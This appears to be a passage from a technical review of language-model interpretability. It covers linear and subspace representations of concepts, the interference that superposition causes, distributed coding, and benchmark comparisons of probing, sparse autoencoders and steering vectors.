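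Regions work less well for concepts that combine freely. Representing every combination of ten languages, three levels of formality and five emotions would take 150 regions but only 18 directions. The directions within regions can cover some of the combinations, but the problem resembles Smith's example of coloured shapes. In Gemma-2-2B, using more regions mostly produced narrower ones, many tied to particular words.

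Hierarchies, such as Osaka within Japan within Eastern Asia, involve both categories and levels. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) fitted linear maps from items to their parents, with separate maps for each level and each of five domains, including places, people and organisms. They used these maps to derive a direction for each parent, such as "part of Japan".

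In Llama-3.1-8B, these directions identified the right parent for 52–93% of test items, depending on the domain. Swapping one parent's direction for another's changed the model's prediction as intended in 35–67% of cases. The maps worked best with about 150 to 250 dimensions, out of the 3,000 to 5,000 in these models.

The subspaces differed between domains. Maps from one domain often still identified parents in another, but steering with them worked much less often, and almost never for some pairs of domains. A person who drew an axis from "specific" to "general" with animal names might therefore get sensible readings for places but be unable to change what the model writes about them using that axis.

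Sakata and colleagues also report that the hierarchies have similar shapes in all five domains. This result is less secure because they compared the hierarchies with raw activations for ordinary nouns, while the hierarchy vectors had all gone through fitted maps and averaging, which could make them resemble one another.

### Concepts spread over layers

A concept may also extend over several layers. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) found one or a few directions for a concept at every layer, measured the activations along each one, and trained a final classifier on all the measurements.

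For toxic chat messages in Llama-3.1-8B, the best combination of layers had an F1 score of 0.73, compared with 0.65 for the best single layer. With ordinary linear regression throughout, the gain was smaller, from 0.65 to 0.69. Combining layers barely helped with untruthful answers (0.890 against 0.887), and in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model a single layer did slightly better.

A reading from one layer can miss useful information. The layers may hold different parts of the concept, or they may hold the same information with different errors, which partly cancel when the readings are combined. In either case, the concept could still be a single direction across layers. If the activations from all the layers are joined into one long vector, a weighted sum of the layers' readings is a reading along one direction in that larger space.

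### What a subspace hypothesis absorbs

Defenders of the linear representation hypothesis can accept much of this evidence by replacing "direction" with "low-dimensional subspace". Each feature then contributes a short list of numbers fᵢ instead of one number, and the columns of a matrix Vᵢ span its subspace:

h ≈ V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + V₃f₃ + …

A concept that needs more than one direction can still be linear in the sense that it occupies a low-dimensional subspace. Weekdays occupy two dimensions, and character counts occupy six. Engels and colleagues agree that the circles they found are linear in this sense, and Beaglehole and colleagues state the linear representation hypothesis in this form. Hierarchies also fit, although 200 dimensions is a lot for a subspace described as low-dimensional.

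The broader hypothesis is easier to satisfy, so satisfying it is weaker evidence. Any 150 average activations fit within 149 dimensions in any model. A subspace is informative only if it has far fewer dimensions than this limit and if interventions confined to it change the model's behaviour as expected. The character-count subspace meets both conditions. Even a subspace that meets both does not determine how a concept's values are arranged inside it. For example, the weekday plane includes the gaps between days, which seem to have no meaning.

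The formula uses the same Vᵢ everywhere, so it doesn't cover regions with their own local directions. It also doesn't cover tacit knowledge, which adds no term to the sum, or a direction whose meaning changes with the task. Smith considered a broader definition of linear representation and concluded that most of the argument still held.

### Which concepts suit a two-ended axis

An axis between two ends suits opposites that have intermediate values and where more of one means less of the other, such as product ratings. Beaglehole and colleagues learned one direction per layer from reviews with one to five stars. By changing how strongly they added these directions, they made two models write moderately positive and negative reviews as well as extreme ones. Clock time also varied mainly along one direction in the weekday experiments.

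A cycle such as the days of the week has no ends. A weekday–weekend axis can still distinguish weekend days from weekdays, but Monday's higher score on that axis doesn't make it more of a weekend day than Wednesday.

Unordered categories cause a similar error. If a model placed Asia, Africa and Europe at the corners of an equilateral triangle, an axis from Asia to Africa would put Europe halfway, as though it were half of each. A text about none of the three could also fall at the halfway point. Using a separate direction for each category, such as "part of Japan", avoids this.

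When a word's meaning depends on context, a person must specify its senses before a direction can separate them. A direction for "Newton" alone, for example, would mix Isaac Newton, the physicist, with Cam Newton, the American football player. Beaglehole and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B between the two. In the examples they give, their method switched cleanly from one to the other, whereas a direction from linear regression produced text that credited Newton with both discovering the laws of motion and inventing the baseball.

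A researcher can check for a curve by collecting texts at several intermediate values as well as the two ends. If the concept lies along a straight line, their average activations should fall close to the line between the ends, in the right order. In the example with counts stored at (t, t²), the points for 0 and 2 are (0, 0) and (2, 4), so on a straight line 1 would be at (1, 2). It is actually at (1, 1), and a probe tested only on the first coordinate would not reveal the difference.

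## How superposition and distributed coding limit what an axis can read

A product rating suits a two-ended axis, but the model also adds the review's language, subject and tone into the same activation. Any active feature whose direction overlaps with the rating axis changes the reading. The size of the resulting error depends on how many such features are active at once and whether they are related to ratings.

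### The arithmetic of interference

Suppose that the linear representation hypothesis holds exactly and that every feature direction has length 1. The activation is h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, so the reading on feature j is

wⱼ · h = fⱼ + Σ fᵢ(wᵢ · wⱼ)

where the sum runs over every other active feature i. The first term is the strength of feature j itself, and the sum is the interference.

In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. If 64 other features are active at strength 1, their positive and negative overlaps with the concept's axis partly cancel. The variances of these overlaps add up to 64 × (1/64)² = 1/64, so the interference has a standard deviation of 1/8, or 0.125. The reading is therefore about 1 ± 0.125 when the concept is present at strength 1, and 0 ± 0.125 when it is absent. A threshold of 0.5 is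 four standard deviations from both, so when the concept is absent, only about one reading in 30,000 crosses it.

Weak concepts are much harder to read. If a concept has a strength of 0.2 and the threshold is 0.1, about 21% of readings fall on the wrong side of the threshold. Strong features elsewhere in the text also add disproportionate noise, because the variance depends on squared strengths. One feature at strength 8 adds as much noise as 64 features at strength 1.

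An error rate that is harmless for one axis can be a problem when reading many. With 100,000 axes and one false positive per 30,000 readings, about three absent features would cross the threshold in each text.

Real models may be more crowded than this example. The sparse autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B used about 160 entries at a time in 2,304 dimensions. If those entries had equal strengths and random directions, the standard deviation would be √(160/2,304), or 0.26, and about 3% of texts without a concept would still score above 0.5. For a concept that appears in one text in 1,000, a monitor would raise roughly 30 false alarms for every true detection. This estimate is rough because real strengths vary and a trained model's directions are not random.

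### Why sparse features share dimensions

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues studied when a network accepts interference by training small networks on artificial features. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network compressed the list of features x into a shorter vector h and then rebuilt it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions. Training minimised the squared error, with more weight on some features than on others.

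"Toy Models of Superposition" describes a small network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important ones and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

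The trade-off is easy to calculate when two equally important features have to fit into one dimension. The network could store the first and always guess the average value of the second, or it could store them in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂, and use the ReLU to remove the negative reading. Opposite directions work perfectly unless both features are present. If each feature is present 10% of the time, the average squared error is 0.003 for opposite directions and 0.031 for dropping a feature. If both are always present, the errors are 0.333 and 0.083, so dropping one is better.

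Features can share dimensions with little interference when they rarely appear together. This sharing also depends on the ReLU, because a version of the network without one never stored more features than it had dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear how far these results apply to real networks. Their experiments show that training can produce superposition, but we can't infer from them how much interference affects an axis in a language model.

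### How many dimensions a linear reading needs

The random-direction estimate describes a typical text. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, by Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, gives a worst-case guarantee. They assume a model has m possible features, of which at most k are active at once, with strengths between −1 and 1. Every linear reading must be within some error ε of the feature's true strength, whichever features are active. They proved that a dimension of order k² log m is enough, and that the dimension must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(m/k), which is not much less.

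The proof that k² log m dimensions are enough uses random directions and requires the cosine between every pair to be smaller than ε/k. At most k features interfere with any reading, so the total interference is less than k × ε/k = ε. The chance that two random directions have a cosine larger than μ shrinks roughly as exp(−dμ²/2), where d is the dimension. The m directions form about m²/2 pairs, so a dimension of order (log m)/μ² makes it likely that every pair's cosine stays below μ. Setting μ = ε/k gives a dimension of order (k² log m)/ε².

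The proof that a model needs nearly this many dimensions holds for any probe vectors, including ones that differ from the stored directions. It uses a table with a row for each probe and a column for each feature, whose entries are the overlaps between them. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, because each probe has to detect its own feature. The table also has a rank of at most d, meaning that at most d independent rows generate all the others.

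A 2003 theorem by Alon implies that a low-rank table of this kind can't have small entries everywhere off the diagonal. So if d is too small, every large enough group of features contains a pair whose overlap exceeds ε/k in magnitude. Turán's theorem, from graph theory, then implies that there are enough such pairs for at least one probe to overlap this much with 2k features. At least k of those overlaps have the same sign. A text that contains exactly k of the features with same-sign overlaps makes that probe's reading wrong by more than ε.

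In this result, the total number of concepts has little effect on the required dimension. Increasing the number of possible features, m, from 10,000 to 100 million only doubles log m, whereas doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples the required dimension. A text that combines many topics is therefore a greater risk to an axis's reading than a model that represents many concepts.

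The k² comes from requiring accurate readings for every combination of active features, including the worst one. In the earlier example, 64 overlaps of 1/64 with the same sign would produce interference of 1, as large as the signal, instead of the typical 0.125. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, drops this requirement. For any one set of active features, if the directions are drawn at random and independently of that set, a dimension of order k log m makes accurate readings very likely.

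The difference is large. With 100,000 possible features, 16 of them active, and an allowed error of 0.5, the random construction of Garg and colleagues requires about 47,000 dimensions to cover every combination. Vompa's formula requires about 2,150 to keep the chance of any misreading on one combination below 1%, if there is no other noise. Vompa's simulations support the formula, but they also used random directions. In a trained model, features that often appear together may overlap more than chance would predict, so the guarantee can fail on ordinary texts.

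### Decoding that takes other features into account

Nonlinear decoding needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions, even to recover every combination of active features. One standard method finds the list of feature strengths with the smallest total size that exactly reproduces the activation. According to *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), this method fails abruptly when there are fewer than about that many dimensions.

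Nonlinear decoding can be more accurate than a linear reading because it can account for other features before measuring the one in question. In the earlier dictionary, French lies along (1, 0) and cooking along (0.6, 0.8). For a French text that isn't about cooking, with activation (2, 0.1), the linear reading on cooking is 1.28. Subtracting French at strength 2 first leaves (0, 0.1), which reduces the reading on cooking to 0.08.

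Garg and colleagues proved that adding a bias and an activation function to a linear probe doesn't significantly increase the number of features it can handle. Vompa concludes that ordinary sparse autoencoders face the same limit, because their encoders also read each activation in one step. A transformer has many layers and could in principle decode in several steps, so it might use a concept that no single axis reads accurately.

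### When overlapping directions are still readable

The earlier probe for "cat" did not respond to "happy" even though their stored directions overlapped. A probe can separate two features in this way even when the cosine between their directions is close to 1. Garg and colleagues give a construction that works for many features, but two are enough to illustrate it. Suppose a model stores one feature along a₁ = (1, 0, 3, 0) and another along a₂ = (0, 1, 3, 0), which have a cosine of 0.9. The probe b₁ = (1, 0, 0, 3) has a dot product of 1 with a₁ and 0 with a₂, so it reads the first feature without interference from the second.

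The stored direction, a₁, is a poor probe here. Its dot product with itself is 10 and with a₂ is 9, so a text with only the second feature scores almost as high as a text with only the first. A difference in means from perfectly matched texts would find a₁ and so give bad readings.

A drawback of this arrangement is that a disturbance of 0.1 in the fourth entry changes the reading on b₁ by 0.3, even though neither feature uses that entry. Garg and colleagues also proved that such arrangements require long vectors. If all stored directions and probes have lengths close to 1 and the readings are accurate, each probe must nearly match its stored direction, and different features' directions must be nearly perpendicular. An analyst who finds a large cosine should therefore measure the overlap between the probe and the other features' stored directions before deciding the axis is unusable.

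### What angles leave out

Interference also depends on how often features are active, which angles alone don't measure. Elhage and colleagues measured crowding by adding up the squared overlaps between one feature and all the others. When this sum is 1, the other features can together activate the direction as strongly as its own feature can. For 100,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the sum is about 24. But if only 64 of the others are active in a text, they contribute 64/4,096, or about 0.016, which is the variance from the first example.

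Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, propose a measure that includes this information. For two features i and j, the effective interference is

Iᵢⱼ = ρᵢⱼ × πᵢⱼ × Mᵢⱼ

The effective interference between two features is ρπM, where ρ is the cosine between their directions, π is the share of inputs on which both are active, and M is the average product of their strengths on those inputs. Two directions with a cosine of 0.5 have no effective interference if the features never appear together. With a cosine of 0.1, the effective interference is 0.08 if the features appear together in 20% of inputs with an average product of 4. It is also 0.08 if they appear together in 1% of inputs with an average product of 80. A monitor would have small errors in many readings in the first case, while the second would make a few readings badly wrong.

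Costa and Tolooshams tested the measure on sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, a small open model. Each autoencoder had 16,384 entries, with about 40 active at a time. In the most constrained versions, which used the same unit-length vectors for encoding and decoding, the total squared overlap among directions rose during training, while the effective interference peaked and then fell. Training separated directions that were active together but left many others overlapping.

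The interactions were still substantial in standard autoencoders, whose encoders and decoders have separate weights. Positive and negative interactions together amounted to roughly 40–50% of the average squared length of the reconstruction, and about 15–25% remained after they partly cancelled. Entries that were often active together tended to have similar decoder directions, but each entry's encoder vector was nearly perpendicular to the other's decoder direction, so the encoders responded little to the overlaps. This is a milder form of the split between a₁ and b₁.

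These percentages describe entries in an autoencoder's dictionary, which may not match the model's own features. If training splits one concept into two similar entries that are always active together, the measure counts strong interference within a single concept. Costa and Tolooshams also warn that a positive interaction need not be beneficial, and that the measure does not show whether a feature affects the model's behaviour.

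A similar calculation would help someone who has chosen an axis by hand. On texts without the concept, a feature's average contribution to the reading is its overlap with the axis, times how often it is active, times its usual strength when active. Suppose a "danger" axis has an overlap of 0.3 with a volcano feature that is active in 0.1% of harmless texts, and an overlap of 0.05 with a complaint feature that is active in 20% of them. If both features have strength 5 when active, the volcano feature adds 0.0015 to the average reading and the complaint feature adds 0.05. But in a harmless text where the volcano feature is active, it adds 1.5, which could easily cause a false positive.

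### Shared parts that carry meaning

An overlap between danger and complaints might also reflect something the two have in common. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) argued that such overlap is an advantage of distributed coding. Someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. A network with similar patterns for the two animals makes this inference automatically, because changing the connections for one also changes them for the other.

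In the example, the first of four units stands for what all apes share and the other three for what distinguishes each kind, so chimpanzees are (1, 1, 0, 0), gorillas (1, 0, 1, 0) and gibbons (1, 0, 0, 1). A weight vector that starts at zero predicts whether an animal likes onions. To learn that chimpanzees do, the network adds 0.5 to the weight of each active unit, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). The prediction for chimpanzees is now 1, and the prediction for gorillas has risen to 0.5.

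If the network then learns that gibbons dislike onions, it lowers the weights of the two gibbon units by 0.25 each. The prediction for gorillas falls to 0.25, still higher than at the start. The prediction for chimpanzees now comes mostly from the unit that distinguishes them (weight 0.5) rather than the shared unit (weight 0.25). Perpendicular patterns would have prevented this spread between animals, but the network would then have learned nothing about gorillas from either fact.

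Hinton and colleagues noted that researchers call the same effect interference when the items are unrelated and the task is just to remember them. The coding they describe also has a limit close to the one for superposition. Units that each respond to a broad range of things can jointly identify one of them precisely, but only if few are present at once. Because the units' effects add together, things with similar patterns tend to have similar effects.

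An axis is also a sum over units, so it has the same tendency. Using the chimpanzee pattern as an axis, scaled to length 1, gives a reading of 1.41 for chimpanzees and 0.71 for gorillas. The gorilla reading is systematic because half of the axis measures being an ape. The choice of anchors determines how much of this shared part remains. Contrasting chimpanzees with cars would probably keep it, but subtracting the gorilla pattern from the chimpanzee pattern gives (0, 1, −1, 0), which ignores the ape unit. The readings on that axis are 1 for chimpanzees, −1 for gorillas and 0 for gibbons.

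Superposition makes readings noisy, and distributed coding makes the axis respond to related concepts. Averaging over many texts reduces the noise but not the response to related concepts. For example, averaging over 100 texts with unrelated mixtures of other features shrinks noise of 0.125 to about 0.0125. But if an axis gives gorillas half the reading it gives chimpanzees, averaging over more texts about gorillas won't change that.

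### Crowding that produces related overlap

The two effects can have a common cause. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. Each feature was the presence of one word, so they knew the features exactly, and the words were correlated as they are in real text.

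When the autoencoder had only 200 dimensions, related words formed clear clusters. In another autoencoder, with 1,000 dimensions, "December" helped reconstruct "Christmas". Suppose two words always appear together and the network stores both in the same direction, each with length 0.71. When both are present, the activation is 1.41 and each reading is correctly 0.71 × 1.41 = 1, with half of it coming from the other word. But if "Christmas" appears alone, both readings are 0.5. A text about Christmas in July, an unusual combination that Vompa also mentions, would then seem to be partly about December.

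The clusters weakened when Prieto and colleagues allowed the network 800 dimensions, and returned when they added weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. A network that keeps features apart and filters out the interference needs a vector of length about 1 for each feature, so the squared lengths add up to about 10,000. If correlated words share directions, that total only needs to be about the number of dimensions. A shortage of dimensions or a penalty on large weights can therefore push a network towards overlaps that reflect meaning. These small networks only reconstructed lists of words, so the results suggest a possible explanation for clusters in language models but don't confirm it.

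Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, call overlap between unrelated features incidental and overlap that reflects a real relationship structural. Marine biology and abstract algebra might share dimensions because texts rarely discuss both, whereas weekdays might share them because their order matters. Ivanov and colleagues analyse such arrangements partly through a score for how much of a dimension each feature has to itself:

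Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

In their example, "rock", "paper" and "scissors" lie 120 degrees apart in a plane. The sum includes the feature itself, so each scores 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or 2/3. Three unrelated features at the same angles would also score 2/3. Their broader method can identify which features share a subspace, but someone still needs to examine the features' meanings, or the texts they appear in, to decide whether the sharing is structural.

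### A test for the two kinds of overlap

A researcher could separate the two effects on a "danger" axis by adding short passages to neutral texts. Some passages would cover unrelated topics, such as stamp collecting or verb endings, and others would cover harmless topics related to danger, such as bad smells or safety manuals. People would first check that none of the texts describes danger.

Crowding should make the readings vary by similar amounts for related and unrelated passages, with an average change near zero. If the axis also measures something that danger shares with related topics, passages on those topics should raise the reading consistently. For example, if unrelated passages changed the reading by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.12, and related ones raised it by 0.35, most of the problem would come from shared content. The spillover between antonym axes followed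 people's associations, which also suggests shared content more than crowding.

The overlap between danger and unpleasantness may come from the anchors rather than the model. To check this, a researcher could rederive the axis from dangerous and harmless texts that are equally unpleasant. If the new axis still detects danger but ignores bad smells, the model distinguishes the two concepts and the original anchors mixed them. If neither new texts nor a trained probe can separate them, that layer probably doesn't distinguish them linearly. Whitening the activations would be a worse check because it changes the overlap from the anchors and the overlap from the model at the same time.

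It is hard to separate chance overlaps from overlaps between related concepts by comparing models of different widths, because they may both shrink in a wider model. The typical cosine between random directions falls from 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions to 0.011 in 8,192, and related words clustered less when Prieto and colleagues increased the number of dimensions. Texts with unusual combinations of concepts would be more useful. If a passage about Christmas in July raises the reading on "December", the axis is partly measuring what usually accompanies December.

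## How well named and discovered directions detect and steer

A direction that picks up "December" from a passage about Christmas may still be the best available tool for finding passages about Christmas. To find out, researchers compare directions from different sources on the same concepts, using the same texts and scoring rules.

### AxBench

Most later comparisons respond to *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). It tested methods at two layers in each of two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Its concepts, in sets of 500, came from the published labels of Gemma Scope's sparse autoencoder features, such as "terms related to online gambling and casinos". For each concept, a language model wrote 144 texts, half of which expressed the concept, to train the methods that need examples.

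In the detection task, each method scores new texts, and its result is the AUROC. In the steering task, the model answers ordinary instructions while a method pushes it towards the concept. An OpenAI model then gives each answer the three ratings that Scherbakov and colleagues borrowed, for the concept (c), the instruction (i) and fluency (f), and the score is again their harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

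Two answers that Jørgensen and Hansen later collected illustrate the scoring. When they steered Gemma towards alcohol and asked how to say "good evening" in French, the output was "Bonsoir" followed by a warning about drinking. It scored 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, which gave 1.5 overall. When they steered Gemma towards China and asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the output was a guide to Beijing. It also scored 2 for the concept, but its 0 for the instruction made the overall score 0.

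The table gives averages over the two models and their layers.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Fine-tuning, LoReFT | – | 0.74 |
| Fine-tuning, LoRA | – | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Difference in means | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.92 | 0.16 |
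| Word counts | 0.91 | – |

Prompting means telling the model to include the concept. LoRA trains small additions to the model's weights, and LoReFT trains an edit to its activations that is limited to a few dimensions.

Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which learns a single vector w for both detection and steering. To detect the concept, it scores each token with ReLU(w · h), where h is the token's activation. During training, it adds w to the activations, scaled by the average of the highest scores in the text, and adjusts w to make the model more likely to write the texts that express the concept. Difference in means detects just as well but steers less than half as well, probably because it takes no account of what the model writes.

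The linear probe also detects concepts as well as difference in means does but steers much less effectively, as expected from the earlier distinction between filters and patterns.

A score of 0.24 could come from about one answer in six scoring 1.5 and the rest scoring 0, so it doesn't mean that every answer is slightly on topic. Prompting scored about 0.7 on the smaller model and about 1.07 on the larger one, while difference in means scored 0.24 on both. Larger models follow instructions better, which helps prompting but has no obvious benefit for steering with a fixed vector.

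### Whom the choice of concepts favours

Every AxBench concept began as an SAE label, so the SAE's dictionary always has an entry for it. A concept from another source might have no entry, and AxBench does not test for this kind of failure.

A bad label lowers only the SAE's score. Suppose an SAE entry responds to casinos and to bright lighting, but its label mentions only gambling. The training texts will then be about gambling, and so will the directions that the other methods learn from them. The SAE has to use its original entry, so it loses points whenever bright lighting appears. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels may lower SAEs' scores.

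Their own results suggest that labels account for most of the gap in detection. When they ignored the labels and picked the entry that best separated the training texts, the AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.92 with the same dictionary. Steering did not improve, so an entry that detects a concept well may still have little effect on the model's output.

The detection task is also fairly easy. Counting words, without using a language model's activations, gave an AUROC of 0.91, so a method that reaches 0.94 may be detecting vocabulary.

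The steering task is hard because the concept usually has nothing to do with the instruction. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, give the example of a model that has to work online gambling into a list of minor noble houses from *A Song of Ice and Fire*. They also corrected a confound in the way AxBench sampled instructions by genre. Scherbakov and colleagues' difference-in-means vectors scored far higher on the same scale, but were tested on prompts drafted for each pair of concepts, where the concept fit more naturally into the answer. Scores from different sets of prompts are not comparable, even when the formula is the same.

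### Probing on 113 datasets

The comparison is fairer to SAEs when people supply the labels and the SAE is used only to help predict them. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made this comparison, mainly on Gemma-2-9B, using 113 yes-or-no tasks that ranged from recognising basketball players' names to guessing whether a headline had made the front page.

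For each task, the SAE probe was a logistic regression trained on the strengths of the 16 or 128 SAE entries whose average activity differed most between the two classes. The baselines used the raw activations and included ordinary logistic regression, nearest neighbours and a small neural network.

With enough methods to choose from, one will win on any test set by luck. To avoid rewarding this, the researchers chose the method with the best AUROC on validation data for each task and recorded only that method's test result. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than without SAE probes.

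Kantamneni and colleagues found that, on average, SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement with as few as two training examples, with classes as unequal as 19 to 1, or with randomly flipped training labels. They had expected SAEs to do better under these difficult conditions because, if a dictionary already contains the right concept, a probe should need only a few examples to find it and should still work when a few labels are wrong.

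They also did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. On the task of detecting the phrase "living room", the best SAE entry had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 after they were translated into French. The researchers then tried the phrase in fifteen other languages, and the entry responded most strongly to English and not at all to French. The entry was automatically labelled as identifying mentions of living rooms, which was too broad. An accurate description would have been "the English words 'living room'".

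In another case, a dictionary entry had the wrong label. The entry picked out places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its label was about names of researchers and scientific authors, so a search by label would have missed it.

SAEs had one advantage when people's labels were unreliable. In a sample from CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical, the majority vote of three large language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On the disputed sentences, a single SAE entry for ungrammatical text agreed with the vote much more often than logistic regression did, although both had used the original labels. A probe with thousands of adjustable weights can fit errors in the labels, whereas the entry's direction was already fixed. However, the vote may itself be wrong about grammar, and logistic regression had also flagged many of the doubtful sentences.

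An earlier report from Anthropic found that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. That report took each SAE entry's maximum activation over all the tokens in a text, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they used the maximum too, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the SAE probes now used every token, while the baseline still used only one. After they added a baseline that learned which tokens to attend to, the share fell to 8.7%. They present the study as one data point rather than a verdict on SAEs, since even a perfect dictionary might help a probe only a little.

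### Better labels for discovered features

If bad labels limit SAEs' performance, better labels should improve steering. Jørgensen and Hansen tested this with the features they had matched to users' tags on Stack Exchange. They steered Gemma-2-9B at layers 17 and 32 and scored the answers with AxBench's method. For comparison, they steered with 100 random features under their original labels from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE features and automatic descriptions of them.

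The random features scored about as poorly as in AxBench. The tagged ones did far better, and for several forums they scored about as well as LoRA did in AxBench. Prompting still scored higher. On the concept rating alone, features nearly matched prompting, so most of the gap in the overall score came from answers that didn't follow the instruction or read badly. Steering with features is what Jørgensen and Hansen call "controlled damage", which makes it more useful for research than for products.

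The comparison with LoRA is uneven because the LoRA figure comes from AxBench's concepts, while the SAE features were tested on tags such as "baseball" and "dinosaur". Prompting also improved with the tags, presumably because a one-word topic is easier to include than a long, automatically generated description. LoRA was also the weaker of the two fine-tuning methods in the table above, scoring about 0.59 on the 9-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.77 for LoReFT. A fair test would fine-tune the model on the tags.

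Selection also affects the scores, because they cover only the best matches between features and tags, which are the best-understood part of the dictionary. Removing the filter for features' effect on the output lowered the scores only modestly. The selected features also steered better than random ones under their original Neuronpedia labels, so the tags helped find better directions as well as better names.

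The judge made mistakes on both sides of this argument. For example, it gave a concept score of 0 when steering towards Spain led the model to write its code comments in Spanish. In a small trial, Danish students generally gave higher scores than the judge, though the trial found no clear bias towards one method. The same pipeline failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with a different set of SAEs, and Jørgensen and Hansen do not explain why.

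Labels that people supplied therefore improved discovered features a good deal. In AxBench, labelled texts raised an SAE's detection score from 0.70 to 0.92, and here users' tags raised its steering to roughly the level of a fine-tuning method. Chosen and discovered directions differ largely in whether the human anchor enters before or after the search.

### Why prompting is hard to beat

A prompt and a steering vector both change activations, so one can compare the vector with the difference between activations with and without the prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) made this comparison in *Steer Like the LLM* and found that, in Llama-3.2-3B, a prompt asking for sycophancy changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others. Most steering methods add the same vector at every token, including those where the prompt would have little effect.

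They therefore let the strength depend on the token:

h′ = h + α ReLU(w · h + b) z

The steering direction is z, and w and b determine how much of it each token receives. If w · h + b is 3 at one token and −1 at the next, the first receives 3αz and the second receives nothing. z, w and b were trained to imitate the effect of prompts, using only the cases where the prompt had worked. The best versions compared favourably with prompting on AxBench and on a test of personality traits.

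So part of the deficit in the AxBench table may come from how researchers apply a direction rather than from the direction itself. The formula also uses one vector to determine where to intervene and another to steer, so it doesn't need a single direction that both detects and steers.

Evidence from larger models is limited. *SteeringControl* (2025) compared five methods on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Success depended on the combination of method, model and behaviour, and bad combinations severely affected behaviours that the researchers had not meant to change. None of these comparisons covers a model near the size of current commercial ones.

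Extrapolating from small models is also risky. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), the effect of steering towards concepts such as Paris or Einstein seemed to change with model size. This trend depended on the combination of measuring strength in raw units, judging by the first token of the answer, and always steering two-thirds of the way through the model. Raw units alone can mislead, because adding a vector of length 10 changes an activation of length 20 proportionally more than one of length 200. With a measure of how specific the effect was to the concept, none of four ways of choosing the units and layer gave a significant trend.

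### Whether a working vector is the model's own

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* questions the usual assumption that a vector that steers well must be the direction in which the model represents the concept. If later layers responded only to the first entry of an activation, for example, adding (1, 0) and adding (1, 5) would have exactly the same effect on the output, although the cosine between the two vectors is only 0.20. A researcher could not determine by steering which of them the model uses.

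Steering may also have a cruder effect than the direction's label suggests. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) warns that an intervention can seem to repair a model's reasoning when it only shifts how often the model gives each answer. If 70% of the correct answers in a test are "yes", a vector that makes a model that guesses at random always answer "yes" instead raises its accuracy from 50% to 70%.

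A vector can also depend on the format of the examples that produced it. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (ICLR 2026) examined function vectors, which researchers extract from examples of a task and add to a model's activations to make it perform that task. These vectors work, but those extracted from open-ended examples of a concept are nearly perpendicular to those extracted from multiple-choice examples of the same concept. The study also found vectors, built from different attention heads, that were more stable across formats.

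A direction can also detect a concept but fail to steer the model. *Representation Without Control* (2026) studied whether a Gemma model takes different risks after a final loss than after one that exists only on paper. The model's activations distinguished the two situations, but steering along the direction at the last token of layer 18 had no effect on its choices. The study leaves open whether steering at another layer or on more tokens would have worked.

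### The feature-recovery test

In *Behavior Is Not Representation* (2026), Shukla tested statistically whether steering vectors encode the concepts they are meant to steer. If a steering vector for gambling encodes gambling, then breaking it down with a sparse autoencoder should reveal the gambling feature among the largest components. Shukla ran this test on 950 concepts, from AxBench and a set about computer security, using four steering methods at five layers of Gemma-2-2B.

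In all 20 combinations of method and layer, the matching feature appeared among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which was not significantly above chance. A random top 20 from a dictionary of 16,384 entries would include any given feature about 0.12% of the time, or roughly one match over 950 concepts. A rate of 0.4% is about four matches, which would be mildly surprising in a single test but not as the highest result of twenty. A true rate of even 2% would have produced about 19 matches, so the test could have detected a weak relationship.

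The vectors computed directly from activations overlapped with some SAE features, but mostly with ones for formatting and syntax. The vectors optimised for their effect on the output changed behaviour most and were nearly perpendicular to the SAE features for their concepts.

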